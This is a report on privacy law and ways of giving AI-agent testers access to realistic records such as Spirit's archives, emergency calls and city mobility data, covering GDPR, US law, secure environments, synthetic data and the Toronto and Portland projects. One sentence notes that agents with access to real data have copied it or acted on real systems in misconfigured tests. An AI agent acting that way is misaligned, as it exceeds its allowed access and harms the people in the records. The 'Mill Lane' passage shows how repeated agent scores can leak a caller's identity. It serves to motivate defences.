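Leaving out whole categories of records protects people better, but it also removes the tasks that depend on those records. Without Spirit's medical and disciplinary records, a developer would have little material for testing how an agent handles sick leave or a complaint about a colleague, where mistakes could do serious harm. Experts quoted in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* questioned how useful the data would be if too much personal information had to be removed.

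### Whose permission counts

Sellers mainly argue that the records belong to the company and would otherwise go to waste. A sale returns some money to creditors and investors, and founders may like that their work survives. Miskell said it was at least "worth something to someone somewhere". Buyers argue that public data does not show how people actually work. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's development of simulated workplaces, wants archives with varied situations, disagreements and judgement calls.

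OpenAI's experiment with simulated tools partly supports the buyers, since access to company records made the simulations much more convincing. But according to MIT Technology Review, no company has published a test comparing training on real archives with the alternatives. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much exposure of employees the benefit could justify.

Privacy advocates reply that owning the records does not entitle a company to expose the people in them. "It's identifiable people," Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Forbes. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, lawyers at the privacy group EPIC, point out that Spirit's employee data goes back to 1986 and includes tax forms and payroll records. Messages may also reveal illnesses, religious beliefs or attempts to organise a union. The two lawyers argue that employees could not enforce a promise by Google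 not to re-identify them, because the contract is between Google and Spirit. The union later gained a say in choosing the assessor, which gives employees some influence but does not by itself give each of them a right to sue.

The owner's permission is necessary, but it covers only the owner's rights. Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that employers should also get workers' express consent. That consent would mean little if workers feared losing their jobs for refusing. Once the company has closed, they can refuse freely, but the seller may no longer be able to reach them.

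Customers have even less influence, since they have no union to negotiate for them. They may have written to complain about a bill or explain why they could not pay. Emails also mention people who never dealt with the company, such as an employee's sick child.

Requiring everyone's consent would make the test environment smaller and less realistic. If each person independently agrees with a probability of 95%, the developer can use about 90% of conversations between two people but only about 60% of those between ten. The simulated office would then have too few of the long group discussions in which an agent has to reconcile conflicting instructions. People with something embarrassing in their messages would probably refuse more often, so the archive would also contain too few conflicts and mistakes.

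### Personal data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to an American startup that offered goods or services to people in the EU. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could work out who they are by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology required. Pseudonymised data can be linked to a person only with information the holder keeps separately, such as a list showing that P17 is Maria. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation.

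In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided whether coded data is personal for a recipient who does not have the key. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with random codes and passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people about the transfer.

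Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the court's main conclusions:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data is not always personal data from the recipient's point of view.
- The duty to inform people applies when the data is collected.

The same scrubbed email can therefore be personal data for the seller, who has the key, and anonymous for a buyer who cannot reasonably identify anyone. Data protection authorities had previously treated pseudonymised data as always personal, according to a Future of Privacy Forum analysis reposted on the blog Centennial Man (2025). The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definitions are identical to those in the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

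The ruling helps buyers more than sellers. The court judged the duty to inform from the viewpoint of the organisation that collects the data, so a startup is not excused from disclosing a sale just because the buyer will see only codes. Few startups would have listed AI developers as recipients of the data when their customers first wrote to them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write this relative approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, opposed the change in February 2026 because it would narrow the definition of personal data. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the member states approve a change.

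Regulators' guidance from 2014 suggests judging whether data is anonymous by asking whether someone can single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them. An archive with one code per person does badly on all three tests, because the codes exist to link records. The Board's 2024 opinion on AI models adds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer who trains a simulated colleague on Maria's emails must therefore consider whether a tester could get it to repeat them.

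### Reusing records for a test

If the records are still personal data, the company needs a legal basis for using them, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. It also has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless those people consent to the new purpose or a specific law permits it. The GDPR's factors for judging compatibility include how the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences, and any safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

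A shop that uses last month's complaints to test its own customer-service agent has a fairly good argument that this is allowed, because the original use and the test both help it answer complaints. The argument is much weaker if the shop closes and sells the complaints to a company that tests agents for banks. Stricter rules require an additional justification for using messages about health or religion.

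The GDPR treats further use of personal data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. This could cover a university's study of how agents fail, but whether it covers a company's routine tests before releasing a product is less clear. A seller that scrubs the records first still needs a legal basis for the scrubbing, even if the result is anonymous, because removing the names is itself a use of personal data.

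### De-identified data in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law, and no federal law bans employers from selling workers' data. About twenty states have broad privacy laws, but most exclude people acting as employees. The California Consumer Privacy Act is an exception and has fully covered workers since 2023. It applies only to companies that exceed certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so it doesn't cover many failed startups.

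De-identified data is exempt from most of these laws' requirements. In California, information counts as de-identified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer something about a particular person or otherwise link it to them. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and contractually require recipients to follow the same rules. Virginia's law and many others have similar conditions. These conditions closely resemble a test the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recommended in 2012.

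These American laws require both a promise and data that is hard to link to people. In the EU, the promise matters only as evidence of how likely identification is. A buyer that can afford lawyers and audits may therefore find the American test easier to pass with the same files.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company promised customers never to share their messages and then sold those messages, the FTC could sue it for deception. The agency has also made companies delete AI models built with improperly obtained data, and it could presumably do the same with a simulated office. Employees have less protection here, because employers seldom promise them that their Slack messages will stay private. The FTC has authority over Google but not over airlines in their role as carriers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy has urged a Senate committee to press for stronger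 FTC oversight of AI businesses.

Bankruptcy law has a similar gap. When a bankrupt company wants to sell consumers' personal information contrary to its privacy policy, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise it. The rule covers people who bought something for personal or household use, not employees. In the Spirit bankruptcy, the ombudsman told the court that the parties had taken "consequential steps" to protect millions of consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*, a Law360 article by lawyers, describes the protection of employee information as particularly weak. Spirit's flight attendants won better terms because they had a union that could object in court, which employees of a small startup rarely have.

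### An artificial trajectory

A developer might buy an artificial trajectory to simulate a commuter in an ambulance test. If the generator used differential privacy with a small ε for each person's complete record, the trajectory is probably anonymous under EU law and de-identified under California law.

A trajectory from LSTM-TrajGAN, by contrast, is an altered version of one real trip, which an attacker can often recognise. It might still be anonymous for a developer who has no other information about people's movements, but probably not for a phone company that has its own location records. If the developer published the trajectory, anyone with such records could try to match it.

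The law also applies to the real trips behind the data. California treats location data as sensitive if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). The 500-metre cells in the Nagoya data would be small enough to count.

### An artificial resident built from one interview

A simulated copy of someone Park and colleagues interviewed is much more likely to be personal data, because it is meant to answer as that person would. Its answers may be wrong, but information does not have to be true to be personal, since the GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves. California's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a company draws about someone to create a profile.

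Removing the name would help little if the other details in the copy still fitted only one person. A tester that could question the copy for hours and search the web for matching details would find it hard to argue under *EDPS v SRB* that it could not identify the participant.

The safest basis for using a simulated copy of an interview participant is that person's consent to this particular kind of test. A company would have to request this consent separately because the original consent covered only academic research. A simulated resident whose answers are invented and whose characteristics come from public census tables would avoid the problem, but would lack the individual detail that the interview was meant to provide.

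### A scrubbed email thread

In the login example, the seller's copy of the thread is personal data as long as the seller can link P17 to Maria. If the startup closes and destroys the key and the originals, the thread does not automatically become anonymous, because other people still have copies of the emails. Any of them who recognised a sentence could search for it in their own mailbox and see who P17 was.

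Whether the buyer's data is anonymous depends on what else the buyer has. A small testing company with only this thread could plausibly argue that it is, provided the text contains no revealing details. The argument is weaker for the buyer of an entire archive in which P17 appears thousands of times. Google may already have copies of some of the emails with the names included, because some of Spirit's correspondents presumably used Gmail. Its promise not to re-identify anyone counts towards the Californian test, but an EU regulator would have to decide whether that promise makes identification sufficiently unlikely.

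A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by writing a new login problem with different people, a different cause and different wording, keeping only the thread's general pattern of a ticket, a discussion and a fix. The result would probably be anonymous in both places, but it would contain only the complications of the real office that the developer had noticed and chosen to keep.

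## Arrangements for giving testers access to realistic data

Developers can protect people by changing the data, for example by inventing a new login problem instead of using the old emails. Or they can leave the data mostly as it is and control who uses it, where they use it and what they take away. Controlling access preserves details that would be missing from every later test if they were removed from the data. But the people in the data then have to trust everyone with access, whereas altered data can be shared with anyone.

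Most arrangements do some of both.

| Arrangement | Who sees the real records | Realism that survives | Who can check the claims | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of altered data | The holder | Whatever the protection leaves, which is least for rare cases | Anyone can attack the data, but only the holder can compare it with the originals | Someone re-identifies people, and nobody can recall the copies |
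| Secure research environment | Approved researchers | Nearly all | Approved researchers | A researcher misuses the records, or a result exposes someone |
| Synthetic data with a verification server | The holder | Some during development, nearly all in the final score | The holder, on request | Repeated scores leak information, or requests pile up |
| Testing inside the holder's system | The holder and the agent | Nearly all | The holder and any auditor it admits | The agent leaks or damages something, or the holder misreports the scores |
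| Independent body that sets the rules | Whoever the rules allow | Whatever the rules allow | The body and whoever oversees it | The body lacks legal authority or expertise |

Publishing chats with their users' consent is an example of public release. Stanford originally planned to keep its simulated interviewees on the university's server, which would have been closer to testing inside the holder's system.

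### Secure research environments

A secure research environment is a computer system, sometimes in a locked room, where approved people can analyse records but cannot copy them. Many statistical offices decide on access with a checklist called the five safes, which Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. For a test of a dispatch agent on real emergency calls, it would work roughly like this:

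- Safe projects: the ambulance service decides whether the test is a proper use of patients' calls.
- Safe people: the testers have training and face penalties if they break the rules. Outsiders who use the US Census Bureau's confidential records, for instance, need "Special Sworn Status".
- Safe settings: the computer has no internet connection and no way to copy files.
- Safe data: the service removes names and anything else the test does not need.
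- Safe outputs: staff check every result before it leaves.

The service can leave more detail in the data if it strictly controls who uses it and where. For instance, it can keep the caller who described a heart attack strangely in the test. Approved outsiders can also compare a protected version of the calls with the originals, so they could run the missing experiment on how redaction changes agents' scores.

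The checklist fits human researchers better than it fits AI agents. An agent cannot swear an oath or go to prison. Many agents run on their supplier's servers, so a computer without an internet connection cannot run them unless the supplier installs the model there. Checking the output is also much harder if the agent has learned from the calls, because staff cannot read the billions of numbers in a neural network, as they would a table of 20, to find out whether it has memorised a patient's address. To keep this arrangement safe, a service would have to let testers evaluate agents without letting them take away a retrained one.

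### Developing on synthetic data and confirming on the real data

Most users can write and debug their programs on synthetic data, then ask the data holder to run the finished version on the real records.

The best-known example is the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a file of artificial people based on a US household survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* explains that the original records link survey answers to tax forms and to records of retirement and disability benefits. Publishing those records would be especially dangerous. Researchers did not need sworn status to get a free account on a server at Cornell University, and the Census Bureau judged their applications only on whether the file contained the variables they needed.

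The U.S. Census Bureau strongly urged these researchers not to publish until it had repeated their analysis on the confidential data, which it did for free, "as resources permit". Without that step, the agencies involved did not guarantee that the file was valid for any research purpose. The Bureau's page still describes how to request validation and warns of delays while staff set up users in a new system. The 2026 ban on noise still allows this use of synthetic data.

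In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Census Bureau researchers Stanley and Totty argue that synthetic data could be good enough for many purposes and that a validation system could resolve remaining doubts. Ruggles, who opposed a similar plan for the ACS, saw the need for validation as a sign that the synthetic records were unsuitable for research. His criticism is strong where researchers are looking for something new, because nobody will submit a program to test for a relationship that the synthetic file gives no hint of.

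This problem affects agent tests less. When the holder runs an agent on real calls, the agent encounters whatever is in them, including things nobody expected. A low score then shows that something is wrong, although the developer may have trouble finding out what.

### One dispatcher on the verification route

Suppose an ambulance service has 10,000 calls from last year, with at most five from any one person, and wants to choose between two dispatch agents.

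1. The service publishes 10,000 artificial calls in the same format as the real ones.
2. The developers build and debug their agents on these calls. Agent A picks the right kind of vehicle for 91% of them, and agent B for 89%.
3. The developers send their agents to the service, which runs both on the real calls on a computer without an outside connection.
4. A member of staff checks the output and releases the two scores, 84% for A and 86% for B.

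The ranking has changed, perhaps because the artificial callers described their symptoms in textbook terms and B handles vague descriptions better. If the service had relied on the artificial calls, it would have bought the worse agent.

The scores can also reveal who called. Suppose the service reports that A got exactly 8,400 calls right. A's developer then submits a version that differs only in sending the wrong vehicle to 7 Mill Lane whenever the call concerns an overdose. If the new score is 8,399, somebody at that address called about an overdose. The staff member who checks the output sees only an ordinary score.

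Rounding the scores to whole percentages would delay the developer by only about seven submissions. The agent can deliberately fail on the first 60 calls of the year, then on the first 30 or 90 depending on the score, halving the range each time until the developer finds the point where one more failure would change the rounded score. After that, the developer can check one address with every submission.

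Adding noise limits the leak. If the service scores each call separately, one person can change the number of correct answers by at most five. But a realistic test also simulates the vehicles, so one call can make an ambulance late for the next call, which delays the call after that. The service can contain this by restarting the simulation every midnight and averaging the 365 daily success rates. A person who called on five days can then affect five daily rates, each by up to 100 percentage points.

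The next table shows the standard deviation of the noise in each score, in percentage points, if the total ε for all scores is 1.

| Scores released | Each call scored separately | Whole days simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 19 |
| 100 | 7 | 194 |

The service can easily tell that B is two points better when it tests on separate calls, but if it tests on whole days, the noise would put A ahead about one time in three. The more realistic test is harder to protect because the people in it affect each other. If the service made the artificial calls from real ones, those calls also use up part of the total ε.

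Repeated scoring also makes the test less reliable. If a developer submits 100 equally good versions that make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 0.9 points too high by luck. The service can reduce both problems by allowing each developer only a few submissions. It can also withhold the real score and report only whether it is within, say, three points of the score on artificial calls. A determined developer could still exploit that answer in the same way as a rounded score.

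Developers will want to know why their agent failed, but showing them the failed calls would expose the data the arrangement is meant to keep private. A member of staff could instead describe the pattern, such as trouble with callers who speak for someone else, and the developer could write new artificial calls that fit it.

### Running the agent inside the holder's system

A data holder can also do all the testing itself and release only the scores, as OpenAI did with its replays. An outside developer would have to give the holder the agent or access to it. The developer never holds the records, which avoids most of the legal questions about whether they are anonymous with respect to the developer.

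The developer may fear that the data holder will copy the agent, and the holder may fear that the developer will keep the data. *The Urban Model Platform* (Herzog, Degkwitz and Verma, 2025) mentions a possible solution called a clean room, a protected computing environment that brings together a company's model and someone else's confidential data without letting either side see the other's contribution. A clean room protects the data while the agent is working, but the resulting score can still leak as much as in the Mill Lane example.

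A data holder takes a larger risk if it allows anything besides fixed numbers to leave. For example, an agent's written explanation of a decision may contain the patient's address. An agent with access to real data can also copy it or act on real systems, as misconfigured tests showed in 2026. The ambulance service would therefore need to disconnect the agent from the internet and simulate the radio, hospital systems and vehicles.

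Outsiders also need to be able to trust the scores. An ambulance service that has already paid for an agent has a reason to report a good result, and nobody else can repeat the test. An auditor with access to the system could rerun a random sample of calls, which would expose the records to one more person but not to every developer.

### Hamburg's Urban Model Platform

Hamburg has built some of the infrastructure that such tests would need. The city's surveying agency and researchers at HafenCity University began work on it in 2022. Officials initially wanted to host all the city's simulation models on their own computers, but the researchers' prototype left each model on its owner's server and gave users a single point of access. A planner can send the inputs for a noise simulation to the platform, which forwards them to the right server and returns the result.

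An open technical standard specifies how each server lists its models, accepts inputs and reports results. City departments, universities and companies can therefore keep their own software and don't have to give their models to each other. The operator decides which models are public, who may run the rest and how long the platform keeps the results. In principle, an AI agent could use such a model to predict what would happen if a bridge closed, without receiving the data behind it.

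The team built most of the software for logins, costs and data protection in 2024, and the city has run the platform since the start of 2025. But Herzog and colleagues report that several social issues were still unresolved, including legally sound contracts, procurement, payments and the overall management of algorithms. Officials decided to start anyway, with models of wind and noise. One official doubted that a steering committee would ever use the platform and expected the committee to keep filing expert reports as PDF attachments.

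Starting with wind was sensible because wind simulations reveal nothing about individuals, but for the same reason they don't test whether the platform can protect people. The city also plans, in its digital strategy, to include simulations of movement. If an agent could recover one commuter's journeys by running such a simulation thousands of times, the commuter would be exposed even though the permissions had worked as designed. Someone would need the authority to limit the number of runs, but it is unclear who.

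The platform also cannot yet run a continuous simulation that takes in live data, so it could test an agent that plans a new housing estate but not one that redirects traffic minute by minute. Most agent tests would need data from companies and residents, which Herzog and colleagues expect to remain hard to get.

### Who sets the privacy parameter?

In all these arrangements, the data holder normally decides how much risk its patients or customers bear. A holder that sells access has a reason to choose a large ε, which weakens privacy, while one that fears a scandal may refuse access. An independent body could weigh the risk to the people in the data against the benefit to the people a better test would protect.

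A body that saw all the agreements could also keep track of each patient's total privacy loss. If ten developers each negotiate ε = 1 with the same ambulance service, that total can reach 10. The body could instead give each developer ε = 0.1, or make them share one set of scores.

The Census Bureau's disclosure review board, the Social Security Administration and the tax authority all had to clear the SIPP Synthetic Beta, so the decision was shared to some extent, but these agencies also supplied the data. A fully independent body might have its own bias, towards too much caution, because people would blame it for a leak but would seldom trace an ambulance agent's mistake back to too much noise in the test data.

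### Toronto's Urban Data Trust

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a similar body for Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront. In 2017 it won the competition to plan the site with Waterfront Toronto, a public corporation set up with city, provincial and federal money. The plans included sensors in walls and concrete, which would have made the district an unusually rich source of data for a digital twin.

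In October 2018 the company proposed that nobody should own the "urban data" from these sensors and that an independent trust should control it, according to Botero Arcila's (2025) history of the project. Anyone who wanted to collect or use the data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have to file an assessment of the effects, and de-identified data would be free for everyone.

Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned that month. She wanted every company in the district to de-identify data at the source, but StateScoop's *Sidewalk Toronto project loses privacy expert over data anonymization policy* reports that Sidewalk Labs would commit only itself to this. The Logic's *Privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigns as adviser to Sidewalk Labs* reports that two days before she resigned, the company's chief executive said the trust should satisfy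 "all but the most extreme advocates".

Cavoukian wanted to alter the data for everyone, whereas the trust would have controlled its use case by case. She argued in Toronto Life's *De-identifying data at the source is the only way Sidewalk can work* that people cannot consent, or withdraw consent, to sensors that record around the clock. Her rule would also have been easier to enforce, because an inspector can check what a sensor transmits. But it would have removed the same kinds of detail that San Diego's traffic counts left out. The trust could have approved more detailed data for tests that needed it, such as one checking whether an agent gives wheelchair users enough time to cross.

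The full plan came out in June 2019. The trust would start as a non-profit organisation with a five-member board and later become a public agency under a new law. Brian Beamish, Ontario's privacy commissioner at the time, set out his objections in a letter to Waterfront Toronto, published as the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Sidewalk Labs' Proposal* (2019):

- The trust could approve a project that the commissioner later found illegal.
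- Until the new law passed, no independent authority would oversee the trust's decisions. Residents affected by them might have no recourse, since they would not be parties to the contracts.
- The city, with its elected council, would have to ask a non-profit organisation for permission to collect data.
- The trust would not cover data that people provide through apps. A travel app that sold tickets for every kind of transport could therefore record a person's movements in detail without the trust's approval.
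- The trust was supposed to balance innovation against the public interest, but nobody had defined the public interest.

Beamish called the aim of going beyond existing privacy law "laudable", and most of his objections concern the trust's authority. He recommended that the province consider a law giving a similar body clear powers and someone to answer to. He also suggested choosing board members for their knowledge of subjects such as data science and de-identification. Sidewalk Labs had proposed representatives of business, academia and other groups, who might not have known what a given ε means.

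The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government in April 2019, arguing that nobody could get meaningful consent in public places or ensure that the data would be de-identified. But in a poll the next month, about 55% of Torontonians supported the project and 17% opposed it.

Sidewalk Labs gave up the project in spring 2020, citing economic uncertainty at the start of the pandemic. The trust never made a decision, so there is no evidence of how well it would have balanced privacy against detail.

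### Replica in Portland

Another Sidewalk Labs project, Replica, did reach a finished simulation. Replica, which became a separate company in September 2019, offered public agencies an artificial population that matched a region's residents and travelled as they did, built from census data, phone locations and other commercial sources. BikePortland's *Metro terminates 'smart city' data project meant to help count bikes* (2021) lists Replica's partners in Oregon as the City of Portland, the transit agency TriMet and the regional government, Metro. They wanted to use the simulation to plan streets and transit, and it would also have been a good starting point for a test environment.

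The project ended in a dispute. Replica told Smart Cities Dive that Metro "wanted to see raw, identifiable data" and that the company had refused on principle. Metro said only that it had ended the relationship after reviewing the draft data. Business Insider's *Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs has abandoned another US smart city project* (2021) reports that Metro also said it had paid Replica nothing.

The emails between them mostly support Metro. Gansky (2025), in *The Politics of AI Systems are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains*, studied more than 1,500 pages of this correspondence, released under public-records law. In the email that began the termination, Metro's lead planner complained that Replica had refused two requests:

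- The agencies wanted numerical margins of error. Replica gave only verbal ratings of which uses it recommended.
- They wanted aggregate information about where the owners of the tracked phones lived and worked, to see whether the data represented rural residents and communities of color.

A margin of error exposes nobody. The home and work figures are not raw, identifiable data either, and Replica could have rounded them or added noise. Gansky quotes only part of the correspondence, so there may have been other requests, but in the quoted emails Replica mainly cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements with its suppliers. A company can use privacy as an excuse to avoid accuracy checks, without any benefit to the people whose data it uses.

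The agencies also had trouble checking the privacy claims. Replica had commissioned an independent audit but would share only a summary, saying the full report contained proprietary information. It assured the agencies that people had given explicit consent to the use of their locations, but did not name the companies that had collected the data. A spokesperson later told a journalist that AT&T was one of them. Gansky considers the claim of consent implausible, because phone customers could hardly have known that their call records might be used in a simulation of Portland.

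### Checking a privacy claim

The Portland correspondence includes a claim that re-identifying anyone in Replica's output was "mathematically impossible". NIST explains why it published its guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025 with the example of an imaginary software vendor that makes almost the same promise. The guidelines are meant to help buyers and other outsiders judge such claims.

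NIST arranges the things to check in a pyramid. The value of ε is the small block at the top, and the exposure of the data during collection is the NIST pyramid's base. An outsider who hears only "ε = 1" therefore knows very little. The 2023 draft of the NIST guidelines suggests several further questions:

- Does ε cover a whole person or only a single trip, and what is δ?
- Who has access to the original records, and how secure are they?
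- Who wrote the software? The draft compares differential privacy to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommends existing software libraries.
- Which groups does the noise harm most?

NIST described the draft as a first step towards standards and certification, so following the guidelines does not earn a vendor a certificate. The guidelines also cannot help much with a claim like Replica's if the company does not use differential privacy or will not disclose its parameters.

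Outsiders can still try to identify real people in the simulated data. The Portland agencies negotiated the right to try to identify people they knew in the simulated population, and would accept it only if they failed. Such a clause is useful, but a planner's failure to find a colleague would have been weak evidence that the data protected privacy.

A better version uses volunteers, say 100 of them. The holder tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include their records, and the outsider examines the release and guesses who is in it. If ε is 1 for each person and δ is 0, the outsider should get at most about 73 right on average, however clever the attack. An outsider who gets 95 right has shown that the claim is false, but if they get only 60 right, the claim may be true or the attack may be poor. Volunteers with unusual lives make the test stricter, because a faulty generator is most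 likely to expose them.

### Checking a realism claim

A developer can easily make a simulation match the data it was given, so an outsider needs data the developer has not seen to test whether the simulation matches anything else. The Portland agencies had travel surveys, passenger numbers and pedestrian counts. They gave Replica most of this data to adjust its model and kept the rest for the test. The contract specified how far the simulation could deviate from each dataset.

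Suppose a city has 100 traffic counters, gives a developer the readings from 80, and holds back the other 20 to check the developer's simulation. If the simulation comes within 10% of the true count at 78 of the 80 counters but at only 9 of the 20, the developer has fitted it too closely to the readings provided, and it doesn't reliably reproduce traffic elsewhere in the city. The check poses little privacy risk because it requires only totals for busy roads.

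Replica's model failed its test. In July 2020 the company proposed looser criteria, but the agencies refused and began to end the contract. Replica blamed the agencies for supplying too little data for the categories that had failed. The agencies replied that Replica had not raised this until March 2020, long after it received the data. The emails do not show who was at fault, but both sides had signed the criteria in September 2019, so Replica could not change them afterwards.

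However, a gap in the contract let Replica change its data sources without telling the agencies, which made most of the agreed demographic tests invalid. Those tests might have caught an error like the absence of old people without cars, whereas counts of vehicles and passengers reveal little about whether the right people make the trips. A tester should therefore require a new test whenever the sources change.

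GovTech Singapore's *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Data* lists seven things to check: similarity to the real data, usefulness, consistency with the rules of the field, coverage of rare cases, fairness between groups, performance on new data, and privacy. For usefulness, it suggests training one model on the real data and another on the synthetic data, then comparing their performance. Stanley and Totty (2025), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*, made a similar comparison for the SIPP Synthetic Beta by running many analyses on both the synthetic and the confidential file. Most users of the synthetic file could not run this comparison themselves, but Stanley and Totty could because they were Census Bureau employees.

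Someone choosing an AI agent needs the same comparison made with agents. The holder runs several agents in both the real and the artificial setting and publishes both sets of scores. This uses some of the privacy budget, but not necessarily much. With five agents and a total ε of 1, the ambulance service could publish real scores with a typical error of 0.35 percentage points if it scored each call separately. That would be accurate enough to show that A and B were ranked in the wrong order on the artificial calls.
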